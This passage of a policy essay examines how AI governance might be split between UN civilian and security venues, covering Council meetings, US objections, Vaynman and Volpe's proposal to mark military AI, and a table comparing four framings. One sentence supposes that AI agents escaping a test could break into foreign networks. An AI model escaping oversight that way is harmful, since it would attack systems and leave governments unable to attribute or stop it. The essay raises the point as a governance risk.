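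The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired another Council meeting in 2024, South Korea held a debate in September 2025, and France convened the meeting that Amodei and Altman addressed in September 2026. By then the main objection came from Washington and had little to do with the Council. The day before the French meeting, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand. Kratsios wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices.

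Other members wanted more. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France called for an international framework, and that Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger rules, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. In 2022, as head of arms control, he had proposed adding AI to the P5 process.

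These meetings don't fully support either side. The Security Council is a security venue, yet it discussed AI in public with company executives and scientists present, and the military did not take over the issue. That counts against a strict version of the objection. But Washington's refusal also counts against the hope that a civilian venue would do better. The United States objects to global control of AI by any body, and in February 2026 it was one of only two countries to vote against the General Assembly's appointment of the scientific panel. Moving frontier AI from the Council to the Dialogue would make the discussion more representative, but it would not bring the United States closer to accepting limits.

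Unlike the Assembly, the Council can bind every state. In 2004 it required all governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Amodei's proposals to the Council included a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make such weapons by any method, so he mostly has companies and private users in mind, and a binding resolution could cover them quickly. But it would also be the kind of rule that worries de Londras, because a few powerful states would write it and all the others would have to put it into law. Amodei's other requests, for common test standards and a system for reporting accidents, depend more on engineers than on the Council.

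Safety institutes are the obvious bodies to develop test standards. But the international network of institutes that the United States launched in November 2024 did not include China, so it could not restrain the US-China rivalry, which matters most.

### Can a general-purpose system be divided?

A split agenda works only if officials can tell which part a system belongs in. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this is hard in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). States can agree to control nuclear technology because it occupies a narrow niche and others can see its plants. AI looks much the same in military and civilian use and is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, which puts it in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" of arms control. An inspector checking that a company was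 not helping the army would need to see its algorithms, training data and records of use, which would reveal both commercial and military secrets.

They propose making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, since the technology itself doesn't separate the two. Governments could require military AI to run on separate hardware, carry a verifiable mark or follow its own safety protocols. They don't expect a global treaty to achieve this, so they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on the standards and enforce them. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, share the cost of compliance and shut out firms that refused.

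This is the most practical suggestion for dividing the subject, but the division is becoming harder to make. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use commercial models for any lawful purpose, which blurs the line between military and civilian systems. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that commercial developers will keep making their breakthroughs publicly, and a security frame could end that. And a cartel of the strongest states and firms, setting rules for everyone, is very close to what Hobson and Corry mean by a global security elite.

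Separate hardware would separate copies of a model but not change what the model can do. Anthropic could not reach the copies of Claude that the Pentagon installed, but they had much the same abilities as the one in an office. So it makes more sense to divide up the questions than the systems. Whether software may launch a missile is a question for the people who run missiles. Whether a hospital's assistant gives accurate answers, or whether a company may train on copyrighted books, has nothing to do with strategic stability. Some questions belong in both groups. A model that finds flaws in power grid software matters to the companies that must repair the grid and to the cyber agencies that expect an attack on it. AI agents that escape a test may break into a foreign network before anyone knows who sent them.

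For questions that are both civilian and military, governments could divide the tasks. After an accident like the Hugging Face attack, cyber agencies could alert their foreign counterparts while civilian testers published what had gone wrong. Governments would have to decide which officials need to know and how soon, but not whether the model was military. The Treasury-led dialogue already handles some of this, but it is exposed to trade disputes.

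Neither venue would fully cover a general-purpose model that a defence ministry trained in secret. The UN panel could not examine it, because the panel's mandate excludes military uses, and nuclear diplomats would have no reason to raise it unless it was meant for nuclear command. Yet rivals would fear such a project most. People who speak in both civilian and security venues also blur the line between them. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told the Security Council in September that it faced "an unprecedented threat". He was using the language of security in a security venue despite the panel's civilian mandate, and he may well have been right to do so.

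None of the four alternatives passes every test, and the ones that do least harm tend to restrain rivals least.

| Option | Keeps control out of military hands? | Limits secrecy? | Avoids speeding up the race? | Restrains rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat AI as a risk | Only if civilians run the tests | Only if they publish the results | Probably, since it names no enemy | Weakly, through shared test methods |
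| Protect humanity | Uncertain, because enforcement may need force | Uncertain, because it may mean surveillance | Yes if rivals share the aim, though a state could race in humanity's name | Gives them a motive but no inspectors |
| Allow only justified emergencies | Limits military measures without ruling them out | Barely, since no condition forbids secrecy | Yes, if leaders apply the conditions honestly | Only if rivals accept the same conditions |
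| Split the agenda | Mostly, except on cyber and biological dangers | Yes for the civilian part | Has little effect either way | Yes on nuclear launch, hardly at all on development |
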